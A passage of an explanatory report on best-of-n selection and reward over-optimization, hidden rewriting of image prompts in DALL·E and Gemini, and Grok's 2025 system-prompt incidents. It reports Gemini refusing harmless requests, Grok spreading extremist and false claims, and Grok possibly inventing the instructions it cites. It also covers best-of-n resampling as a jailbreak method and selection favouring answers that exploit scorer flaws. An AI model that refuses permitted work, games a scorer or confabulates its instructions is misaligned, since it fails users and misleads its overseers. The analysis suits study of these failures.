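where the sum covers all possible answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing. If selection removes half of the model's answers and makes the others twice as likely, it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Developers usually want a small divergence, because a model that stays close to the original is more likely to keep its other abilities.

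For best-of-n, the divergence is at most

ln n − (n − 1) / n

The derivation replaces each answer with its rank u, the share of the model's answers that score lower. The rank of a single answer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks has the probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer of rank u by this factor. The divergence is the average logarithm of the factor, ln n + (n − 1) ln u, over the winning answers. The average of ln u over these answers is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

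| Candidates (n) | Largest possible divergence (nats) | Largest possible win rate over a single answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Many earlier papers treated the formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The derivation above assumes that ranks vary continuously, so no two candidates are ever the same. If a model has a finite number of possible answers and n is greater than one, the true divergence is always below the bound, but the gap is tiny when repeats are very unlikely. If no answer has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 64 candidates and a δ of one in a million, that is 0.008 nats.

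The gap can be large for short answers. Suppose a model says "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the reward model prefers "yes". With 64 candidates, at least one is almost certain to be "yes", so selection roughly doubles the probability of that answer. The divergence is then about 0.69 nats instead of 3.17. Beirami and colleagues found a similar gap for the question "What is the capital of France?", which a model answers in nearly the same way every time.

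The last column of the table gives the limit on how often the selected answer can beat a fresh one from the same model when the reward model scores both. The limit is n/(n + 1), because the fresh answer has one chance in n + 1 of being the best. For WebGPT's 64 candidates this is 98.5%, but people preferred the selected answer only 68% of the time. Some of the difference must come from disagreement among raters, and the rest comes from the reward model, which often gave the highest score to answers people didn't prefer.

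*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of best-of-n finding a rare answer that exploits a flaw in the scorer depends on how probable that answer is and how many candidates the deployer generates. If one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets a top score, the chance that such an answer appears among the candidates is 0.4% for n = 4, 6% for n = 64 and 63% for n = 1,000.

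Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-n is also an effective way to jailbreak a model if a user chooses among the answers and wants a harmful one. A model that complies with a forbidden request 1% of the time has a 47% chance of complying at least once in 64 attempts.

### Over-optimization

A reward model only approximates human judgment, so selecting answers too aggressively for a high score can lower the quality that the score is supposed to measure. This is called over-optimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly over-optimization happens.

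Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model then generated n answers, a proxy chose one, and the gold model graded it. As n increased, the proxy's score for the chosen answer kept rising, but the gold model's score rose and then fell.

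The gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the formula above. The number a describes how much selection helps at first, and b how quickly over-optimization erodes the benefit. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b).

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 (values invented for this example). A score of 0 is the average for a single answer, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it. The score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to a divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 candidates.

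| Candidates | Divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 candidates is hardly better than choosing from four. The first 16 candidates already provide 90% of the possible gain, so a deployer would have little reason to approach the peak.

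Gao and colleagues chose the shape of the curve from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and the curve then accurately predicted the result of an experiment with 60,000. Larger proxies led to higher peak gold scores, and a and b changed smoothly with proxy size. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 was little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) observes that the 2022 experiments produced no explicit formula for the effect of the amount of data. A larger language model gave better answers but gained less from selection. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's, so upgrading the model would not let a deployer use many more candidates safely.

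Ordinary random error in the scores can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the noise varies as much as the quality does. An answer that scores two points above average then has an expected quality one point above average. A higher score still predicts a better answer, however many candidates there are. For quality to fall, the errors must behave differently, for example by being larger for unusual answers than for typical ones.

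Even with a perfect scorer, generating more answers would soon bring diminishing returns. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states that if quality is normally distributed, the best of N answers is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations better than a single answer. Doubling this limit requires raising N to its fourth power, for example from 16 to 65,536.

The exact peaks in these experiments probably don't carry over to human raters, because the gold model labeled its pairs without any inconsistency and shared its architecture with the proxies. The results for reinforcement learning also differ from WebGPT's. In these experiments, it improved more slowly than best-of-n at first but reached a higher gold score.

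### Coverage and a more cautious rule

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains why best-of-n can get worse as n grows and proposes a selection rule that doesn't. The paper measures the reward model's accuracy by ε, the root-mean-square difference between its score and the true quality of the answers the language model ordinarily writes. ε can be small even if the reward model makes large errors on rare answers, because rare answers hardly affect the average. But best-of-n can make a rare answer up to n times as likely, so the harm from such errors can grow with n.

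The other important quantity is coverage, which describes how well the model's own answers include the good ones. Huang and colleagues compare the model p with a better model p* and define

C = average of p*(y) / p(y) over answers y written by p*

If the model is right 10% of the time, and the better model gives the same right answers without the wrong ones, the better model is ten times as likely to give each right answer, so C = 10. A high C means that the model covers the better model's answers poorly.

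Leaving out constants and logarithms, and measuring quality from 0 to 1, best-of-n falls short of the better model by at most about

C / n + ε√n

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second term grows, because the reward model has more chances to make a serious mistake. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.54 for 20 candidates, 0.20 for 100, 0.33 for 1,000 and 1.00 for 10,000, where it no longer guarantees anything.

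Even with the ideal n, the shortfall of best-of-n is proportional to ε^(2/3) in the worst case, whereas the theoretical minimum for any method is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-n can come close to the minimum if no single answer has a much higher ratio p*/p than the average. This condition holds for tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, as in the example with C = 10.

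Huang and colleagues call their own method inference-time pessimism, because it doesn't fully trust high scores. It works as follows:

1. Generate N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ for which max(0, r − λ) / β, averaged over the N scores r, equals 1. The deployer chooses β, and a larger β gives a lower cutoff and more caution.
3. Generate new answers and consider them one at a time. Reject any that scores λ or less, and accept the others with probability (r − λ) / (r_max − λ), where r_max is the highest possible score.
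4. Return the first accepted answer. If N answers have failed, return one more without checking it.

Suppose the first four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the highest possible score is 1, and β = 0.15. The cutoff is 0.5 because the top two answers exceed it by 0.4 and 0.2, and (0.4 + 0.2) / 0.15 = 4, which averages to 1 over the four answers. In the second batch, the method accepts an answer that scores 0.9 with 80% probability and one that scores 0.7 with 40% probability. Best-of-n would always choose the answer that scores 0.9. If the reward model has badly overrated that answer, the method limits the damage, because selection can make no answer more than about r_max/β times as likely as it was before, however large N is.

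With the right β, the shortfall is at most proportional to ε√C, which matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor. Once N is large enough, generating more answers can't weaken this guarantee. But the right β depends on ε and C, which a deployer doesn't know, so they have to find β by testing.

Huang and colleagues tried the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and mathematics and chemistry questions from a general knowledge test. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, compared with its accuracy without selection. Best-of-n chose from 8,192 candidate answers.

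| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The pessimistic method did better than best-of-n in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest difference was on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n gave worse answers than no selection. The comparison also favors the pessimistic method, because it used the best β for that method but a fixed, very large n for best-of-n. Replacing a poor reward model with a good one helped much more than changing the selection rule.

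### The case for ordinary best-of-n

Block, who worked on the pessimistic method, later co-wrote a defense of ordinary best-of-n. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that the earlier theory measured the wrong thing. They report that, with a well-chosen n, best-of-n mostly beat the pessimistic method in the earlier experiments, either by giving better answers or by needing fewer candidates.

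The earlier proofs concerned the answers' average quality on a numerical scale, which nobody observes directly, since reward models usually learn from pairwise comparisons. Sriraman and Block instead measure the win rate, the probability that the chosen answer is better than a fresh one from the original model, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misranks two answers from the original model. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good by this standard as any method can be, apart from a logarithmic factor. The pessimistic method can be arbitrarily worse than the best achievable.

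Best-of-n still deteriorates if n is too large. Sriraman and Block's simple remedy is to generate N answers and pick one at random from the top N/M. With N = 1,600 and M = 16, for example, the deployer picks one of the 100 highest-scoring answers. The result is similar to best-of-16, and generating more candidates doesn't make it worse. The deployer still has to choose M, and if it can choose n well, ordinary best-of-n does about as well with fewer answers.

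The two theories differ partly because they treat rare disasters differently. If the computer shop's chatbot tells a customer to pry out a laptop battery, win rate counts this as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy sentence. Win rate is a reasonable measure for style and general helpfulness, where most differences are small. A deployer worried about a few dangerous answers should use average quality, on a scale that scores those answers as very bad, or remove them first with a separate safety filter.

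*Whether or Where?* (2026) lists HedgeTune, Best-of-Poisson and Best-of-Tails as other proposed remedies. Best-of-Tails adjusts how much it relies on the highest scores according to how those scores are distributed.

### Recognizing the best candidate

Generating a good answer is often easier than picking it out from the others. If each attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of being right, 64 attempts include at least one right answer 99.9% of the time, but picking one at random still succeeds 10% of the time. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes the same gap in agents, where the remaining room for improvement is in selecting answers rather than generating them.

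Recent models can be poor at telling attempts apart. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examines the scores that one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models gave to 180 attempts at 36 computer tasks, five per task. Each task had both successful and failed attempts, yet 139 of the scores were between 0.45 and 0.55. The median difference between the two highest scores for a task was 0.049, and for 14 tasks it was below 0.02. When scores are this close, a slight error in one can change which attempt ranks first.

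Scoring candidates together may help. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small model that uses the whole set of candidates to estimate whether each one is correct. Its estimates were more reliable, which improved selection and let the software stop generating early.

### The cost of unused answers

WebGPT did an especially large amount of work on answers that went unused, because each of the 64 attempts at a question could involve up to 100 browser actions, or 6,400 in total. Running the attempts in parallel keeps the wait short but needs more hardware.

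*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to reduce the computation by abandoning weak candidates before they are finished. This works because the score of an unfinished answer often predicts its final score. One example is a request for help with stealing from a bank account. One answer began by refusing and another by explaining how hackers usually start. The reward model scored these openings 2.92 and −1.88, and the finished answers 8.19 and −0.50.

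The method starts far more answers than one graphics processor (GPU) has the memory to finish. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the unfinished answers, and the software drops a fixed share of them, such as the lowest-scoring half. The rest continue until memory is nearly full again. The user gets the highest-scoring finished answer.

In tests with Llama-3-8B, one GPU running this method reached scores for which ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs. High scores don't prove that the answers were better, so Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo compare them with the best of 120 candidates:

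| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,920 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 51.9% |
| Best of 3,840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative rejection | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

Speculative rejection won more often than the best of 3,840 answers with two of the three models. The gain was small for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions and wrote shorter answers, leaving fewer chances to drop any. The method can also drop an answer that starts badly and improves, and early scores probably predict final ones better for some prompts than for others. It doesn't prevent over-optimization either, and because it makes thousands of candidates practical, generating too many becomes easier.

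Another way to reduce computation is to generate fewer candidates for easy prompts. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025), in *ABoN*, give the example of two prompts, one for which a single answer is good 95% of the time and one for which it is good 5% of the time. With 25 candidates each, the harder prompt gets at least one good answer 72% of the time. If the software instead tries 10 candidates for each and gives the remaining 30 to whichever prompt still has no good answer, this rises to 87% with the same total of 50 candidates. In tests on ordinary prompts, their method was competitive with an even split of 20% more candidates.

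A developer can also generate the extra candidates during training instead of at every request. Sun and colleagues note that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on the highest-scoring of several sampled answers. The trained model can give better answers in one attempt, but the deployer can no longer switch the selection off.

### Parallel attempts in products

Google gave subscribers Deep Think, a slower mode of its Gemini app that makes parallel attempts at difficult problems. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, published in August 2025, describes a model that generates many ideas at once and considers them together, "even revising or combining different ideas over time", before it answers. This goes beyond best-of-n, which has to return one of its candidates unchanged. If one attempt contains the right method and another the right calculation, combining them can produce an answer that no single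 attempt contained.

In *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, Doshi (December 2025) credited this parallel reasoning for the new version's results, including 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, when the model could also run code. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports a score of 84.6% on the same test for the February 2026 version, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of parallel attempts, because the two systems also use different generations of Gemini.

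## Hidden additions to image requests in DALL·E 2 and Gemini

A deployer can also change the user's request before it reaches the model. This is easy to do unnoticed in an image generator, where the user sees only the finished picture. If somebody asks for "a firefighter", the deployer's software can add the word "female" and send the longer request to the model, with nothing to mark which words the user wrote.

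### The signs in DALL·E 2's pictures

OpenAI opened its image generator DALL·E 2 to a limited group of users in April 2022, and some of them complained that its pictures were biased. That July, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a new technique, "applied at the system level", for requests that described a person without giving a race or gender. After the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't publish the percentages behind this figure, so the share of users who said this could have risen from 1% to 12%, or from 8% to 96%.

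The announcement didn't explain how the technique worked. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how a Twitter user, Andy Baio, found out the same day. He gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", and it drew people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". This would make sense if OpenAI's software was adding those words to the end of the request, because the model would have taken them as the text for the sign.

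Other users got similar results. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) quotes the researcher Jamie Simon as saying that generated pictures rarely contained coherent text unless it was in the prompt. The signs were therefore good evidence that OpenAI was adding words, but they couldn't show how OpenAI chose those words. A spokesperson told New Scientist that OpenAI added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population.

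### Google's two faults

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to create images of people, and within three weeks users were sharing historically inaccurate ones. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) reports that a request for one of America's Founding Fathers produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man and an Asian man, and a request for a pope produced an Indian woman. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) describes another notorious request, for a German soldier in 1943. Google paused all images of people on February 22.

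The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan described two faults. First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, which suits a request for football players or someone walking a dog, but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Second, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests altogether.

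The second fault could make the first harder to correct. A user who got inaccurate images of the Founding Fathers would naturally ask again for white men. Gemini was supposed to follow such a request, but Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* relays a report that it seemed to refuse every request for images of white men. Platformer also blames the refusals on rewritten prompts. Google's account is more plausible here, because adding a few words to a request wouldn't normally make a model refuse it, though a rewritten request might set off a safety check.

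It is unclear how common the false pictures were. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked for a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an engineer, a teacher, a social media influencer and a gay couple, and Gemini drew white people each time. So Google was adding diversity to some requests that didn't need it while missing others where it would have fit. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a note seen by NPR (2024) that the tool's bias was "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing before launches.

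### What Google confirmed about rewriting

Raghavan refers only to "tuning" and doesn't mention added words. Ars Technica inferred that words were being added from the pictures and from a user who claimed to have got Gemini to describe its own instructions. Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that Google might be adding ethnic terms to requests, or might be generating, say, ten images and showing the four with the darkest skin. The second method would be a form of output selection, and the two are hard to tell apart from the pictures alone. However, users also reported finding unrequested ethnic terms on signs in Gemini's pictures, which ranking by skin tone wouldn't explain.

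The most detailed account comes from unnamed employees whom Solana quotes in *Google's Culture of Fear*, an article openly hostile to Google's diversity policies. They said Gemini passed each image request to a smaller language model, which rewrote it before it reached the image generator. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become a request for an Asian mechanic in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. Google had supposedly trained this smaller model on examples that a third model wrote from several pages of diversity instructions.

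If this is right, Raghavan's "tuning" could refer to training the model that rewrote the prompts, so the two accounts are compatible. Prompt rewriting is the most likely explanation for the false pictures, but Raghavan confirmed in his post only that Google deliberately made Gemini show a range of people.

### A doctor and a German soldier

The trouble with such a rule is that it applies to whatever the user left out, and people leave things out for different reasons. Suppose the software adds "Asian woman" to any request that describes a person without giving a race or gender:

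| Request | Race or gender given? | Does the request already settle it? | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor | No | No | A perfectly good picture of a doctor |
| A German soldier in 1943 | No | Almost entirely | A false picture of the German army |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | Yes | Partly | No change |

The rule treats the doctor and the soldier alike because neither request contains the words it checks for. The software would need information about the German army to tell them apart. A list of historical subjects to exempt would help, but some are less clear-cut than they look. The Washington Post points out that several cardinals whom observers considered possible future popes were Black men from African countries, and that archaeological evidence shows Black people lived in Viking-era Britain.

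Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much the added words reduced accuracy in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They used a language model and Wikipedia to work out who took part in 756 roles in historical events. Two volunteers checked a sample and found about 93% of the answers correct. The researchers then asked OpenAI's DALL·E 3 for pictures of the participants, with and without a phrase asking for diverse racial groups. Software sorted the faces into seven racial groups. The middle column below gives the share of these groups that a picture correctly included or left out.

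| Request to DALL·E 3 | Groups correctly included or left out | Groups shown beyond the historical number |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With a request for diverse racial groups | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, after checking Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

In the last version, a language model first looked up who had taken part and added this to the request. This more than made up for the loss, so a deployer can avoid much of the problem by having the software check the facts before adding anything. Wan and colleagues report losses for gender too, but one set of gender scores is identical to two decimal places for DALL·E 3 and another image model, probably because of a copying mistake. OpenAI's API also rewrote everything sent to DALL·E 3, including the plain requests, so some of the extra groups in the first row may have come from OpenAI's own additions.

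### What DALL·E 3 showed its users

OpenAI launched DALL·E 3 in October 2023 as part of ChatGPT, which turned the user's request into more detailed prompts for the image model. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, without correction, most people in the pictures looked white, female and young. OpenAI therefore had ChatGPT describe people more diversely when the user hadn't described them.

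Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*, discusses ChatGPT's leaked instructions for rewriting image requests. They required ChatGPT to state each person's descent and gender, to keep its choices "grounded in reality" and to leave the origins of fictional characters unchanged. ChatGPT also had to "silently modify" requests that named celebrities, even if the user had asked for no changes. Users could click on a picture to read the rewritten prompt, but they could not see the instructions ChatGPT had followed to write it.

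Developers who used DALL·E 3 through the API received the rewritten prompt with the picture, in a field called revised_prompt. In an example from Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the rewriting expanded a six-word request for a watercolor of the Seattle skyline to more than 80 words, adding a setting sun and Mount Rainier in the distance. The rewriting was mostly meant to improve the pictures, since OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?* explains that very detailed prompts gave much better results. It also warns that developers could not switch the rewriting off.

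In *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer had asked for OpenAI's logo on a green background. ChatGPT's rewriter changed the request to an emblem of "openness and artificial intelligence", and the resulting image was a green coin with a dollar sign. The developer could at least see where the request had gone wrong. An OpenAI employee replied that developers could ask the rewriter to leave simple prompts alone.

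OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting a request can change its meaning, and that early versions sometimes added people to a scene or gave human features to nonhuman things. In an experiment with 1,891 participants by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, described by the technology site The Decoder, DALL·E 3 did better than DALL·E 2, but automatic rewriting removed nearly 58% of its advantage. Extra detail probably helps most when users don't have a particular picture in mind.

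Outsiders could also use the rewritten prompts to test the diversity rule. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* found that DALL·E seemed to add diversity when a request included "a group of", while a request for just "rich people" produced a prompt that didn't mention diversity. Anyone who saw only the pictures would have struggled to find this odd distinction.

OpenAI could have applied its rules more reliably by accepting slower responses. On its internal test of how well prompts followed the rules, ChatGPT scored 60.8 with the original instructions and 64.0 with improved ones. The score rose to 77.1 when a second language model revised the prompts again. OpenAI launched with only the improved instructions for reasons of speed, performance and user experience. The scores are useful only for comparing these versions.

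### What current tools disclose

OpenAI retired DALL·E 3 from its API in May 2026. Its newer image models don't return a revised prompt when a developer sends them a request directly, according to OpenAI's API reference, *Images*. OpenAI's *Image generation* says that if the developer goes through a chat model instead, that model automatically revises the request and the API returns the new text.

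Google offers developers more control over its Imagen models, but its disclosure has a gap.

| Service | Does software revise the request? | Does the developer get the revised text? |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (retired) | Always | Yes |
| OpenAI's newer models, direct request | Not stated | No |
| OpenAI's newer models, through a chat model | Yes | Yes |
| Google's Imagen | By default, but developers can switch it off | Only if the original has fewer than 30 words |

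Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, which gives the 30-word limit, presents the feature as a way to add detail, not diversity. It doesn't give a reason for the limit. Services that return the revised text send it to the developer, who can decide whether to show it to the person who asked for the picture.

The Gemini pictures have also influenced what American government agencies can buy. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025) cites the false images of popes, Vikings and Founding Fathers and attributes them to the model's training, though the evidence points at least as much to changes to users' requests. The order requires agencies to buy only language models whose developers haven't deliberately built in partisan or ideological judgments, unless users ask for those judgments or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet the disclosure requirement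 by publishing documents such as the system prompt, which can also set a chatbot's political tone. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that agencies should apply the resulting guidance to image tools too.

### Should deployers correct a biased default?

If a user asks for a picture of a doctor without describing the person, the model's training data largely determines who appears, so leaving the request unchanged doesn't make the result neutral. If a model draws a man nine times out of ten, a user who gets four pictures has a 66% chance of seeing only men, compared with 6% if the model draws men and women equally often. The default can also be less accurate than a corrected version. The Washington Post found that another model, Stable Diffusion XL, showed only non-white people as recipients of social services, although 63% of food stamp recipients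 in the United States were white.

Mitchell would rather fix the training data than the requests. This would address the cause of the bias, but it is slower and more expensive, and it can also go wrong. OpenAI found that filtering sexual images out of its training data had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, so it loosened the filter. A deployer with a biased model already in use has good reason to change the requests in the meantime.

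The secrecy is much harder to defend than the additions themselves. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge how biased a model is. Anyone who tested DALL·E 2 after July 2022 was testing the model and the added words together, and could have concluded that OpenAI had fixed the model itself. Offert and Phan argue that the change hid racial injustice instead of confronting it and served OpenAI's commercial interests.

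Users also can't disagree with a deployer's additions unless they know what they are. Weights based on the world's population won't match the demographics of doctors in Lagos or Osaka, and OpenAI concedes that its choices may not match any particular culture. Publishing a list of blocked words helps people evade it, but showing the words added to an image request carries little risk of this, since users can normally specify a different person. Google's developer console already has a button that shows an expanded prompt and lets the developer edit it before generating anything. With a similar feature in Gemini, a user who asked for a German soldier in 1943 could have deleted the extra words before seeing the picture.

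## Grok's system prompt incidents and the publication of system prompts

A system prompt applies to every conversation, so adding one sentence can change a chatbot's answers to all its users at once. This happened three times in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has its own website, but its mistakes are unusually public because it also replies to posts on Musk's social network X when users tag @grok. xAI responded to the incidents by publishing Grok's system prompts, but the published text didn't include all the text the model was given.

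### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

On the weekend of February 22, users asked the new Grok 3 model who spread the most misinformation, with the "Think" setting on to display the model's reasoning. The reasoning referred to an instruction not to mention Donald Trump or Musk. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) reports that TechCrunch reproduced this once. A user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the instruction, which VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* quotes: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

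The instruction told Grok to disregard some of the sources it found but didn't ban either name, so the answer could still look like a fair summary of the evidence. Someone who read only the answer would have had little reason to suspect a hidden rule.

By Sunday morning, Grok was naming Trump again. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, confirmed the instruction and said that xAI had removed it as soon as users pointed it out. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed an employee hired from OpenAI who had changed the prompt without asking anyone and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". If this account is accurate, one person could change what Grok told everyone without a second person's approval.

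Babuschkin also wrote that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it asked Grok to do. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) notes that the prompt contained a line against displaying it. Babuschkin said this line was only meant to keep the prompt from slipping into ordinary answers. That is plausible, since users were able to read the prompt and got the instruction removed within a weekend.

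### May 2025: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

On Wednesday, May 14, Grok began telling X users about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of what they had asked. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that it spread this false information for several hours. Users could notice the problem without reading the system prompt because the replies had nothing to do with their questions. February's instruction affected only answers about misinformation, so it could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

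xAI's statement, as IT-Online quotes it, blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt of the reply bot on X, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) adds that somebody made the change in the early hours of May 14. Grok also cast doubt on the death toll of the Holocaust that week, and xAI did not immediately clarify whether the same change was responsible.

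xAI didn't name the employee or publish the wording. The only version of the wording came from Grok. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*, Grok reported an instruction to accept the genocide narrative as real and to reflect it "even if the query is unrelated". The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) records a similar reply, in which Grok described itself as "instructed by my creators". This would explain the irrelevant replies very well, but a model can also invent a plausible instruction to account for what it has just written.

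The change had bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without a review and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.

### July 2025: the published line and the unpublished ones

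Less than two months later, the public could read a controversial change to Grok's prompt. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes another new instruction, to assume that media viewpoints are biased.

On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the prompt's line about political incorrectness that day and paused Grok's replies on X that evening. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the posts to the weekend's update. Anyone who had read the published prompt might have made the same connection.

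Three days later, xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to other software had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI tested the instructions to find out which ones were causing the posts, partly through ablations, in which a tester removes one part at a time and checks whether the behavior changes. It identified three:

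- One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- One told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- One told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and the last two could appear in the prompt of almost any social media bot. But Grok also read the posts it replied to, so if a thread contained extremist posts, an instruction to match their tone favored an extremist reply. xAI concluded that the lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

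Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that the line about offending people did not appear anywhere in the history of Grok's published prompts. Outsiders looking for the cause on GitHub could therefore find only the line about political incorrectness, which xAI did not blame. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, traced xAI's later edits to the published prompt:

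| Date in 2025 | Change | In the published prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| July 4 weekend | xAI adds the line about politically incorrect claims | Yes |
| July 7 | An update brings back the old instructions | No |
| July 8 | xAI deletes the line about politically incorrect claims | Yes, with a date of July 9 |
| July 12 | xAI adds a line allowing "politically incorrect" replies if they are well substantiated | Yes |
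| July 15 | xAI deletes a line allowing vulgarity and tells Grok not to adopt the beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok | Yes |

The one-day difference in the deletion date may just reflect time zones. xAI restored nearly the same line on July 12, which showed that it didn't consider the published line the main cause. The timing supports this, because the line had been in place before the old instructions came back and the worst posts followed. But the line and the old instructions could have acted together, and xAI's statement gave no figures from its tests. Czopek (2025) argues in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too.

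The July posts resulted from xAI's own update, which a rule requiring employees to get approval for prompt edits might not have prevented. Neumann and colleagues attribute the posts to "unauthorized changes", but that was xAI's explanation for the May incident.

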